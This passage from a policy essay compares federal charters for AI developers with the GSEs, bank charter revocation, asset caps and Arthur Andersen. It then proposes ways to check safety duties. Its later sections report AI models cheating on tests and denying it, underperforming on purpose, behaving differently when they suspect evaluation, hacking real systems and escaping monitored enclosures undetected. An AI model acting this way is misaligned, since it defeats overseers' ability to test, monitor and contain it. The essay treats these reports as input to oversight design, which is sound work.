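This protects home buyers, because the mortgage market keeps working while the owners and managers are replaced. It also means that the threat of revocation played no part in supervising these companies. A valuable charter is supposed to make its holder careful, and few were worth more than Fannie Mae's, but managers could lose that value only through insolvency or an act of Congress. They underestimated the risk of insolvency and lobbied against such legislation.

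The conservatorship, which Paulson meant to be temporary, has lasted more than eighteen years. President Trump said in June 2026 that he was still considering a sale of shares to the public (Wolak, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*, 2026). In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to deal with the companies' ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). By mid-November the push to privatize the companies had faded (Pascus, *How the push to privatization fell apart*, 2026). Any sale would have to settle what the Treasury is still owed on its investment, which was more than $340 billion at the end of 2024, and whether the government would back the companies afterward.

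The FHFA's stronger legal powers fixed OFHEO's weakness but also made the agency more useful to a president, and it has become less independent than Congress intended. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down its director's protection from dismissal. Bill Pulte, whom Trump appointed director in 2025, made himself chairman of both companies' boards, so he both supervised and led them. He also made the mortgage allegations that Trump used to try to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve.

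### What caused the failure

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission split along party lines, six to four. Its majority found that the two companies contributed to the financial crisis but were not a primary cause, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. The majority said the companies followed Wall Street into risky loans to regain market share, please investors and earn bonuses, and that HUD's housing goals mattered only marginally. Wallison, who dissented, blamed the goals. He argued that they led the companies to buy huge numbers of subprime and other risky mortgages, and that few investors realized how many.

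Loan records support the majority on the wider crisis. At the end of 2008, about 6 percent of the loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660 that the GSEs had bought or guaranteed were seriously delinquent, compared with 28 percent of such loans in private securities. The goals still had some effect on the companies themselves. When the FHFA criticized Fannie Mae's high-risk purchases in September 2008, it named meeting the goals as one motive, along with revenue and market share. However, many of the worst losses came from loans to people who had not fully documented their incomes, and few of those loans counted toward the goals.

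Mudd argued that no company confined to mortgages could survive such a nationwide fall in house prices. There is some truth in this, since Countrywide and Washington Mutual, which had no GSE charters, also got into serious trouble. Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, written with two other Republican members, was likewise skeptical of any single-cause explanation.

But the market does not explain why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had so little capital. If they had held 4 percent in capital against all their mortgages, as banks did, they would have had about $212 billion, nearly enough to cover the $229 billion they lost. This calculation is rough, because some of the recorded losses later reversed and better-capitalized companies might have bought different loans. Still, it suggests that the capital rules were the most direct cause of the bailout.

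The charters help explain why those rules stayed weak. Lenders to an ordinary company would have demanded more capital or higher interest. The implied guarantee removed that pressure, and the profits from it paid for lobbying against stricter rules. The Commission's majority called the combination of private profit, government backing and a public mission "fundamentally flawed".

The Federal Home Loan Banks also had a federal charter and an implied guarantee, but they came through the crisis without a Treasury bailout. They are owned by the lenders that borrow from them, so no outside shareholders were pressing for growth, and they lend only against collateral. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed because they combined the guarantee with ambitious shareholders and thin capital.

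### How Sallie Mae gave up its charter

Congress created Sallie Mae, the Student Loan Marketing Association, as a GSE in 1972 to buy student loans. By the mid-1990s its charter had become less attractive. In 1993 Congress had imposed a yearly fee of 0.3 percent on many of the loans Sallie Mae held. The charter also confined the company to a business that was likely to shrink because the government had begun lending to students directly.

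A 1996 law let Sallie Mae's shareholders vote to convert it into an ordinary company, and they did so the following year. A new holding company moved the business into subsidiaries without federal charters, while the old GSE gradually paid off its debts. The GSE set aside Treasury securities to cover the remaining debt and dissolved in December 2004, almost four years before the law's deadline of September 2008.

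The GSE's creditors kept the protection they had expected, and students could still get loans throughout. But Sallie Mae wanted to give up its GSE status, and it continued to profit from a separate federal guarantee on student loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had much larger debts and nothing comparable to gain. Congress could apply the same method to any privileges it gave AI developers, by setting a date after which new contracts would no longer carry them.

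### AI developers and federal backstops

Jayapal's AI charter would include no Treasury credit line, tax exemption or special status for a company's bonds, so it would not by itself create an implied guarantee. Investors could still come to expect one if the government depended on a developer or had invested heavily in its success.

The possibility of government support for AI developers became a public argument in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's data centers. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. In an interview released the same week, he had predicted that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort" for AI. He later said he had meant disasters such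 as a huge cyberattack, not failed investments. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promised no federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed.

Investors probably won't believe such denials, since they ignored the ones in Fannie Mae's prospectuses for decades. Sacks's point about competition is more convincing. In 2008 the government had no substitute for the two mortgage companies. If several AI developers can serve the same customers, a policy of letting one fail is believable, but it would become less believable if mergers or failures left only one or two.

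A guarantee would make it cheaper to borrow for data centers, so developers could train more powerful models sooner. Some might also be less inclined to rush releases, because they would have less fear of running out of money. The greater danger is to enforcement, because the public would lose money whenever the Charter Authority delayed a valuable model from a developer whose debts the Treasury had guaranteed. In the spring of 2008, officials who needed help from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relaxed a capital rule that the regulator had good reason to keep.

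OFHEO's other weaknesses would also matter in AI. The companies it supervised had better-paid experts and far more political influence, and they controlled much of the information it needed. Frontier developers have the same advantages. The law should let the Authority spend its charter fees without an annual vote in Congress, as the FHFA can. Congress should also leave promoting AI to another agency. Fannie Mae could defend its growth as a service to homeownership, and an AI developer could similarly defend its own by citing competition with China.

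The parallel is weaker for the harms themselves. A regulator can measure mortgage losses in money and require a company to hold enough capital to absorb them, but it has no comparable figure for the risk that a model will escape human control. The Treasury could repay Fannie Mae's creditors after the company failed, but money would not undo an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped design.

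If Congress decided to support AI investment, an explicit guarantee would be safer than an implied one. Under a 1990 law, federal agencies must budget for the expected cost of the loans they guarantee, so Congress would have to limit the guarantees and vote on their cost. It could also charge developers a fee and refuse further guarantees to any that broke its safety conditions. Congress never voted on the size of the subsidy that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac received through their implied guarantee, and the subsidy did not appear in the federal budget.

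## Threats to revoke the charters of large banks

No regulator could revoke Fannie Mae's charter, but officials have several ways to shut down a national bank. They have never used these powers to close a large, solvent bank for misconduct, although some of the world's biggest banks have admitted serious crimes. HSBC, Credit Suisse, BNP Paribas and TD Bank paid heavy penalties and kept their American businesses. If governments treat AI developers the same way, milder penalties will matter more than the threat of losing a charter.

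### Four ways to end a national bank

| Route | Grounds | Who decides | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture suit, 12 U.S.C. 93(a) | Directors knowingly break the national banking law, or let staff break it | A federal court, after the Comptroller sues | Very rare, and apparently never against a large bank |
| Termination hearing, 12 U.S.C. 93(d) | Conviction for money laundering or for breaking certain reporting rules | The Comptroller, subject to review in court | No national bank appears to have lost its charter this way |
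| Loss of deposit insurance | Unsafe practices or violations of law | The FDIC, after a hearing | Rare |
| Receivership | Insolvency, very low capital and several other grounds | The Comptroller, who appoints the FDIC as receiver | Common, but almost always for failing banks |

Section 93 of title 12 of the U.S. Code contains the first two routes, a suit to forfeit the charter and fines. The forfeiture suit dates from 1864. The Comptroller has to prove in court that the directors acted knowingly, and those who took part are personally liable for the damage. Fines are much easier to impose. Before adjustment for inflation, they can reach $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation and $1 million a day for a knowing violation that causes the bank a substantial loss or brings it a substantial gain.

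Congress added the termination hearing in 1992, after the collapse of BCCI, an international bank that had laundered drug money. If a national bank is convicted of money laundering under section 1956 or 1957 of the federal criminal code, the Comptroller must issue a notice of intent to terminate its charter and schedule a hearing. The Comptroller may, but does not have to, do the same after a conviction under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for and report suspicious transactions.

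Even when a hearing is mandatory, the Comptroller does not have to revoke the charter. The Comptroller has to weigh five factors: how much directors and senior executives knew, whether the bank had policies meant to prevent the crime, how fully it cooperated, what controls it has added since, and whether the local community would lose needed banking services. A bank can improve its case after it is caught by cooperating and adding controls. The last factor favors banks with many branches, regardless of their conduct.

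Losing deposit insurance would ruin most banks even if they kept their charters, because ordinary savers would leave. The FDIC has seldom terminated a bank's insurance. When it does, it must continue to insure existing deposits for at least six months, which gives customers time to move their money.

Receivership is the only route that officials use regularly. The FDIC took charge of the 465 banks that failed from 2008 to 2012, most of them small. Large banks have gone into receivership too, including Washington Mutual in 2008 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, but only once they were failing. A conviction for money laundering is also a legal ground for receivership, so the Comptroller could in principle seize a healthy bank that had been convicted.

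### HSBC in 2012

From 2006 to 2010 HSBC's American bank had far too few people watching for money laundering. Until at least 2009 it gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, and it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa Cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the bank. Other parts of HSBC had spent years removing the names of Iranian, Sudanese and other sanctioned customers from payment messages so that American banks' filters would not flag the payments.

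HSBC admitted all this in December 2012 and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. It signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement instead of pleading guilty. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises. The government prosecuted none of HSBC's employees.

Treasury emails reproduced in *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, show how the threat to HSBC's charter entered the discussion. On September 4, 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money laundering section told other agencies that it was considering a guilty plea for Bank Secrecy Act violations. Six days later, George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve in a letter that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble through Europe and Asia.

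When the agencies spoke again on September 11, OCC staff explained that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on the charter, and that they could not rule one out. Officials from Britain's Financial Services Authority replied that even the threat of revocation could cause "a global financial disaster." Senior Justice Department officials wanted to understand these consequences before going further, but David Cohen, a Treasury under secretary, later testified that Treasury had told them it could not offer a meaningful assessment. The strongest warnings therefore came from HSBC's home government, which had its own reasons to protect the bank.

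On November 7 Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting with HSBC's executives and made them a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the deferred prosecution agreement, with a deadline one week away. HSBC negotiated for another month and got easier terms. In the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score lost the whole year's bonus. In the final version, only senior executives faced this penalty, and a failing score "could" cost them the bonus.

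Republican staff wrote this account of a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted it. The Justice Department gave them no records of its deliberations, so the emails show what Treasury officials heard but not what Holder thought. Holder did tell senators in March 2013 that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute them," though he withdrew the remark two months later after heavy criticism. His remark and the emails together are good evidence that fear of the consequences protected HSBC from a conviction, though officials also worried about the bank's access to dollars and the effect on other banks.

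The law did not require a hearing on revoking HSBC's charter, because the proposed plea was for Bank Secrecy Act violations. The possibility of a hearing still gave HSBC's defenders an argument against charging the bank at all.

### Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas in 2014

After the criticism over HSBC, prosecutors looked for a way to convict a large bank without closing it. In May 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping American customers evade taxes and agreed to pay $2.6 billion. In June BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, agreed to plead guilty to breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and to pay almost $9 billion.

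Prosecutors had first consulted the Federal Reserve and New York's banking regulator, which indicated that neither bank would lose its license if convicted. This was easier to arrange than it would have been for HSBC, because both banks did much of their American business through state-licensed branches in New York and neither was pleading guilty to an offense that triggers a hearing under section 93(d). New York did bar BNP Paribas from clearing some kinds of dollar payments for a year, which hurt its business with oil and gas traders but did not affect the rest of the bank.

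Both banks kept operating, and no financial crisis followed. A large bank can therefore survive a criminal conviction, at least when regulators have promised to let it keep its licence. But a bank with that promise can treat any other penalty as a business expense.

In May 2025 a Credit Suisse company, by then part of UBS, pleaded guilty to helping rich Americans hide more than $4 billion from the tax authorities. Some of this conduct came after the bank's 2014 guilty plea and broke its plea agreement. The new penalty was about $511 million, far less than the 2014 penalty.

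### TD Bank in 2024

TD Bank, N.A., the American arm of a Canadian bank, was the tenth-largest bank in the United States when it pleaded guilty on October 10, 2024. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), senior executives did not let the compliance budget grow from year to year, even as profits and risks rose. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing its cash deposits.

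The national bank pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to run an inadequate program against money laundering, file inaccurate reports on large cash transactions, and launder money. Its parent, TD Bank US Holding Company, pleaded guilty to two counts of causing the bank to violate the Bank Secrecy Act.

This division mattered because section 93(d) requires a hearing only after a conviction under section 1956 or 1957. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) charged the national bank under section 371 of the criminal code, the general conspiracy law, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024) uses the same section. Section 1956 has its own conspiracy clause, and a plea under that clause would have obliged the Comptroller to schedule a hearing. The holding company pleaded guilty to Bank Secrecy Act offenses, which can lead to an optional hearing, but section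 93(d) does not apply to holding companies.

In a letter to the Justice Department that month, Warren (2024) accused prosecutors of arranging the charges to spare TD what she called the bank "death penalty." The department answered in December that it had consulted the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and Canada's bank regulator before deciding on charges. It said it had also considered the harm a prosecution might do to innocent people. It did not say whether it had chosen section 371 to avoid the hearing.

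The choice of charges avoided the hearing, whatever the motive. Rabobank's national bank in California, which had handled suspicious cash from near the Mexican border, had made a similar plea in 2018. It pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct an OCC examination and also kept its charter.

Warren's phrase "death penalty" overstates what TD escaped, because the Comptroller could easily have justified leaving the charter in place. The bank had partly cooperated, had begun repairs and had more than a thousand branches. But without a hearing, the public lost an inquiry into how much the senior executives who had set the budget knew, which is the first of the five factors. By December prosecutors had charged more than two dozen people over the laundering schemes, and only two of them were TD employees.

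The financial penalties were still severe. For the first time, the Justice Department applied a rule that allows a fine for every day a bank lacks an adequate program. At $500,000 a day for 3,587 days, the fine would have been about $1.8 billion, but TD received a 20 percent reduction for its cooperation and corrective work. Forfeited money and regulators' penalties brought the total to about $3.09 billion. TD also had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

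### Asset caps at TD and Wells Fargo

The OCC also capped the total assets of TD's two American banks at $434 billion, the amount they held on September 30, 2024 (OCC, 2024). If TD misses its deadlines for fixing its problems, the OCC may make the banks cut their assets by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of delay. Three full cuts would reduce their assets by about a fifth. TD also needs the OCC's consent to open a branch, and its directors must justify its spending on the fixes before it pays a dividend.

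The OCC has also listed what it might do if TD disobeys: more fines, higher capital requirements, and tighter limits on growth, business activities and dividends. The list does not mention TD's charter. In a separate order, the Federal Reserve warns of "additional and escalated formal actions," such as further penalties and corrective measures.

The cap has been less confining than it looks. It covers only TD's American retail banking, so TD's securities business can still expand, according to Banking Dive. American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap* reports that TD sold securities and let less attractive loans run off, which cut its American assets to $386 billion by the summer of 2025 and gave it $48 billion of room to grow in more profitable lines. The cap was still in force when TD reported its results for the second quarter of 2026, which showed earnings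 of US$595 million at its American bank, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*.

TD has nevertheless spent heavily on the repairs. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) puts the cost at US$561 million this year, and TD expects to finish its main repairs in 2027. It also hopes to open 100 American branches by the end of 2028. Regulators have to approve the branches, so TD has a commercial reason to finish the repairs on time.

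Wells Fargo's longer experience better shows what an asset cap can do. Its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve limited the company to the $1.95 trillion of assets it held at the end of 2017. Wells Fargo at first expected the cap to last about a year, but the Federal Reserve did not lift it until June 2025, after more than seven years.

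Over that period the assets of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo's largest rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo turned away large deposits and lost business. Wells Fargo replaced its chief executive and much of its board, abandoned the sales targets and rebuilt its risk controls. The cap was not the only cause of these changes, since the scandal had already driven out one chief executive and regulators had issued many other orders. But unlike a one-time fine, the cap grew more expensive every year, and the bank could end it only by satisfying the regulator.

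Progress was still slow. In 2022, while the cap was in place, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. A limit on growth does little to protect the customers a company already has. Even this penalty proved inconvenient for officials in April 2020, when the government wanted Wells Fargo to make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic and the Federal Reserve had to relax the cap.

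An AI regulator could similarly freeze the amount of computing power a developer uses for training until the developer corrects a safety failure. Hospitals and businesses would keep the models they rely on, so the regulator would have less reason to hesitate than if it were closing the developer down. It would need a separate power to suspend a model that was already dangerous.

### Arthur Andersen and the cost of closing a large firm

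Prosecutors once brought down a very large firm, Arthur Andersen. It was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world, with about 85,000 employees, and it audited the energy company Enron. As Enron came under investigation in late 2001, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of documents. The Justice Department indicted the whole firm for obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Since a convicted firm could not audit public companies, Andersen gave up that work at the end of August.

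Many of Arthur Andersen's clients left when the firm was indicted, before the verdict, and some had left even earlier because of the Enron scandal. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

Andersen did not get the leniency that large banks have enjoyed, and its case shows that a government can close a big company quickly if the company's customers can go elsewhere. Four other large firms took over most of Andersen's audits, along with many of its partners and staff. Andersen held no deposits, and its failure did not threaten to bring down its rivals.

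The case also made prosecutors more cautious. Thousands of people who had never handled an Enron document lost their jobs over a conviction that was later overturned. Deferred prosecution agreements became far more common in the following years. Lanny Breuer, who led the Justice Department's criminal division during the HSBC case, said shortly before the settlement that he had to consider employees who had done nothing wrong and other companies that a prosecution might damage. A regulator that closed an AI developer by mistake could expect a similar reaction, and might find it politically impossible to close the next one.

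### Switzerland and Credit Suisse

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, could withdraw a bank's licence but could not fine it. In the years before Credit Suisse collapsed, FINMA completed eleven enforcement proceedings against it over matters including money laundering controls and the bank's surveillance of its own executives. FINMA issued reprimands, ordered the bank to fix problems and required it to hold more capital against some risks. It never tried to withdraw the licence, and the scandals continued.

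The regulator had not forced Credit Suisse to close, but customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs in the last three months of 2022. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy the bank, with large public guarantees. Officials had prepared a plan for winding up Credit Suisse in an orderly way in such an emergency, but they did not use it because they feared it would start an international crisis.

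FINMA has since asked for the power to fine banks and to hold individual managers responsible. Its experience suggests that the power to close a bank is a poor substitute for penalties a regulator can use every year. It also shows that a plan for closing a company is of little use if the officials in charge do not trust it.

### Do lower penalties work because revocation exists?

Eight days after TD's guilty plea, the OCC closed the First National Bank of Lindsay, an Oklahoma bank with about $108 million in assets, where examiners had found false records and signs of fraud. The fraud had used up the bank's capital, while TD was solvent, so the difference in treatment was not simply favoritism toward large banks. Small banks have also kept their charters after convictions, as Broadway National Bank in New York did after it pleaded guilty to Bank Secrecy Act violations in 2002 and paid $4 million.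 Officials close banks mainly for running out of money, and most banks that run out are small. For misconduct alone, regulators prefer fines, monitors and, at the largest banks, limits on growth.

Defenders of this practice say that revocation can be useful even if it is rare. Scholars of regulation often describe penalties as a pyramid, with warnings at the bottom and closure at the top. Companies accept the lower penalties because they know refusing would lead to worse ones, so a regulator that can impose a frightening final penalty will rarely have to.

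HSBC's case gives this argument some support. The bank's executives came to Washington to argue against a guilty plea, and to avoid one they accepted a record penalty and five years under threat of prosecution. But they also negotiated easier terms than those the attorney general had called final. They could because the government was as anxious as they were to keep the bank open.

The evidence from TD is less favorable. Its failures began in January 2014, barely a year after HSBC's settlement, and lasted almost ten years. The law on termination hearings was in force the whole time, and regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly warned about its monitoring, but none of this persuaded TD's executives to spend more. Credit Suisse broke its agreement after 2014 even though American and Swiss officials could both have ended much of its business. The threat therefore failed at some of the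 banks where it was most needed. It may have worked at others, because a bank that obeys the law out of fear for its charter will not appear in court records.

The Federal Reserve did not have to threaten Wells Fargo's charter to make the bank change, because every year under the asset cap was costly enough. If lower penalties can work this way, they depend less on revocation than its defenders assume.

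In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test for AI oversight. If nobody has ever used or tested an authority to stop a system, they call that authority "a claim, not a fact." They do not want regulators to aim for a high number of stops, and they find the number of decisions changed after an objection more telling. By that measure, the power to revoke a bank charter seems to have influenced prosecutors more than banks. It helped dissuade the Justice Department from seeking to convict HSBC, but it is hard to find a bank that changed its conduct because of that power before being caught.

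An AI charter law could avoid some of these problems. It could require a public hearing whenever the regulator finds that a developer has committed a grave safety breach, regardless of which crime prosecutors charge or which company in the group pleads guilty. It could keep the hearing separate from any decision to close the company, so that officials could schedule a hearing without fearing a panic. The regulator could also rehearse a closure in normal times by having a few hospitals and government offices move their work to another developer's models for a week. If the rehearsal went badly, the regulator would know what to fix before it had to threaten to revoke a charter.

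## Writing safety duties as charter conditions

A regulator has to show that a company breached its charter before it can punish the company. Bank examiners can often do this with arithmetic, because many of a bank's duties concern amounts of money. Nobody yet knows how to express an AI model's safety as a number, but some of the narrower duties in Pramila Jayapal's plan and similar proposals are easier to check.

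### How a capital ratio works

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets, counting safer assets at less than their full value:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Treasury bonds count at 0 percent of their value, most home loans at 50 percent and most business loans at 100 percent. A bank with $200 million of Treasury bonds, $400 million of home loans and $400 million of business loans therefore has $600 million of risk-weighted assets. If it has $66 million of capital, its ratio is 11 percent. When business loans go bad, both numbers fall, and a 1991 law, 12 U.S.C. 1831o, prescribes what happens next:

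| Losses so far | Capital left | Ratio | Legal category | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $66 million | 11.0% | Well capitalized | None |
| $12 million | $54 million | 9.2% | Adequately capitalized | Needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits |
| $24 million | $42 million | 7.3% | Undercapitalized | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
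| $36 million | $30 million | 5.3% | Significantly undercapitalized | Regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
| $48 million | $18 million | 3.3% | Critically undercapitalized | Receivership or conservatorship, normally within 90 days |

The boundaries between the first four categories are 10, 8 and 6 percent. A bank enters the last category when its capital falls to 2 percent of its unweighted total assets. This bank is in that category because its $18 million in capital is 1.9 percent of its remaining $952 million in assets. Real banks must also meet several other ratios.

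An examiner can recompute a bank's capital ratio from its books, and the regulator has little choice about how to respond when the ratio falls too low. Capital also protects depositors directly, since each dollar covers a dollar of losses. A good score on an AI safety test is only evidence of how a model might behave, and it doesn't cover any losses.

Banks can still manipulate the ratio, as IndyMac did when it backdated capital, and governments can loosen it. In March 2026 the three federal bank regulators proposed new capital rules for the largest banks. Kress argues in *Courting Crisis* that these would substantially weaken the existing rules. In a speech published in June, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr compared this kind of deregulation to cutting back on insurance (Federal Reserve 2026).

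### Copying the ratio for AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to give AI regulators similar numbers. A developer with worse numbers would have to isolate its models more strictly, deploy them more slowly and undergo more audits. One number, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

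Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would have a score equal to 40 percent of its training compute. If a rival then built a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's autonomy would drop to 0.4 and its score would halve, although it had become no safer. The formula would also give a powerful model in strict isolation a score near zero, even though staff could quickly connect it to other systems. Mehta would address this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models.

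Another number is the hours experts spend trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta suggests counting each hour of testing with full access to the weights as one hour and each hour through the public interface as a fifth of an hour, so 1,000 hours of public-interface testing would count as 200. Hours from testers who depended on the company would count for less. Mehta would also discount repetitive tests, since a developer could pay for them to raise its total. The remaining number scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the tests used to calculate it.

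Bank regulators can check their risk weights against long records of which loans defaulted. AI regulators have no such record of catastrophes, so they could calculate all three numbers and still not know what level was safe.

### Weight security and incident reports

Examiners could check the security of model weights much as they already check banks' computer systems. They would count the people and programs able to copy the weights, look for unexplained transfers in the logs, and hire a team to attempt a theft without warning the staff. A charter could require the developer to meet one of the five security levels that RAND, a research organization, described in 2024. These range from stopping amateurs to withstanding attacks by the most capable governments.

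These checks are fairly reliable against known methods of attack, though a foreign intelligence service might succeed where a test theft failed. A developer could game them by guarding one official copy while researchers used others on less secure machines. Examiners would therefore need a complete inventory of copies and should search for any missing from it.

It is much easier to measure how quickly a developer reports a known incident than to tell whether it has found every incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case while preparing records for METR, an independent testing organization. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes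 the wider search that followed, in which an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic found no further cases as serious.

A company that searches less carefully will have less to report, just as TD Bank could not report suspicious payments it never monitored. So a charter should require complete logs and let examiners search samples of them, preferably with another company's model. Examiners should also be suspicious of a developer that reports far fewer incidents than its rivals.

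### Testing before release

An examiner can confirm that a test took place, who ran it and how much access they had. The results are harder to interpret. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, may have been prompted poorly, or may have failed on purpose. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognized.

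Tests of how a model chooses to behave are even less reliable, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published findings on this in December 2026. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

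A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states. By the company's own scoring, awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, an earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for hardly estimating how the model's behavior changed.

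peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a quick experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that this was a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result tentative, but it suggests that a new model can look much better in an obvious test than it really is.

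Safety tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in safety tests with similar choices in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. A regulator cannot correct test scores by a fixed amount, because some overstate a model's safety and others understate it.

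Some models also cheat to pass tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined on hacking tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats the amount of cheating it detects as a minimum because its monitor may miss some.

Government testing carries its own risks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the task. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI added before resuming most of its work. Jayapal's government testing facilities would need such controls from the start.

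A charter can still require developers to give outside testers full access and to adopt specific safeguards for any dangerous ability the testers demonstrate. Good behavior in a test should not count as proof that a model is safe.

### Unreleased models inside the company

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe internal models that are hard to contain even in tests. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some want to keep them for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports that view, since unreleased models carried it out.

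An examiner could require a register of internal models, showing who uses each one, what systems it can reach and how much of its activity the company monitors. Records of computing use would help the examiner find any model the company had left off the register. Developers already produce some of this information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment.

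A short review may miss a great deal. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, during internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute would rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated approvals.

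Live monitoring is becoming less dependable too. Developers commonly use one model to watch another, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated enclosures, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its written reasoning. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards, but companies may also remove safeguards for internal research.

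The register is therefore fairly easy to check, but a limit on internal use is not. A developer could avoid a limit on "deployment" by describing months of ordinary work as testing. The charter should define internal use by what a model can access, such as the company's own code or the internet.

### A safety officer and a shutdown drill

An examiner can quickly confirm that a developer has a chief safety officer, and can check the officer's budget, access to models and right to address the board. Finding out whether the developer takes the officer's advice seriously takes longer. The best evidence is decisions that the developer changed after the officer objected, but it could stage a few minor changes or keep serious objections out of the minutes. Private interviews with the officer's staff would make such deception harder. Reporting to the board may also help less than it seems to. *Limits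 of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites management research showing that boards cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once.

Shutdown is easier to measure. Operators of nuclear reactors regularly time how quickly the control rods drop. An AI examiner could similarly choose a model without notice and time how long the developer takes to stop every running copy. A developer might leave some copies out of the drill, so examiners should compare the results with chip activity. The drill would not test whether the developer could stop stolen or published copies, and its results may not predict what would happen if a capable model were interfering. It would at least show whether the company had a working procedure and staff who knew how to use it.

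### The case for supervision by judgment

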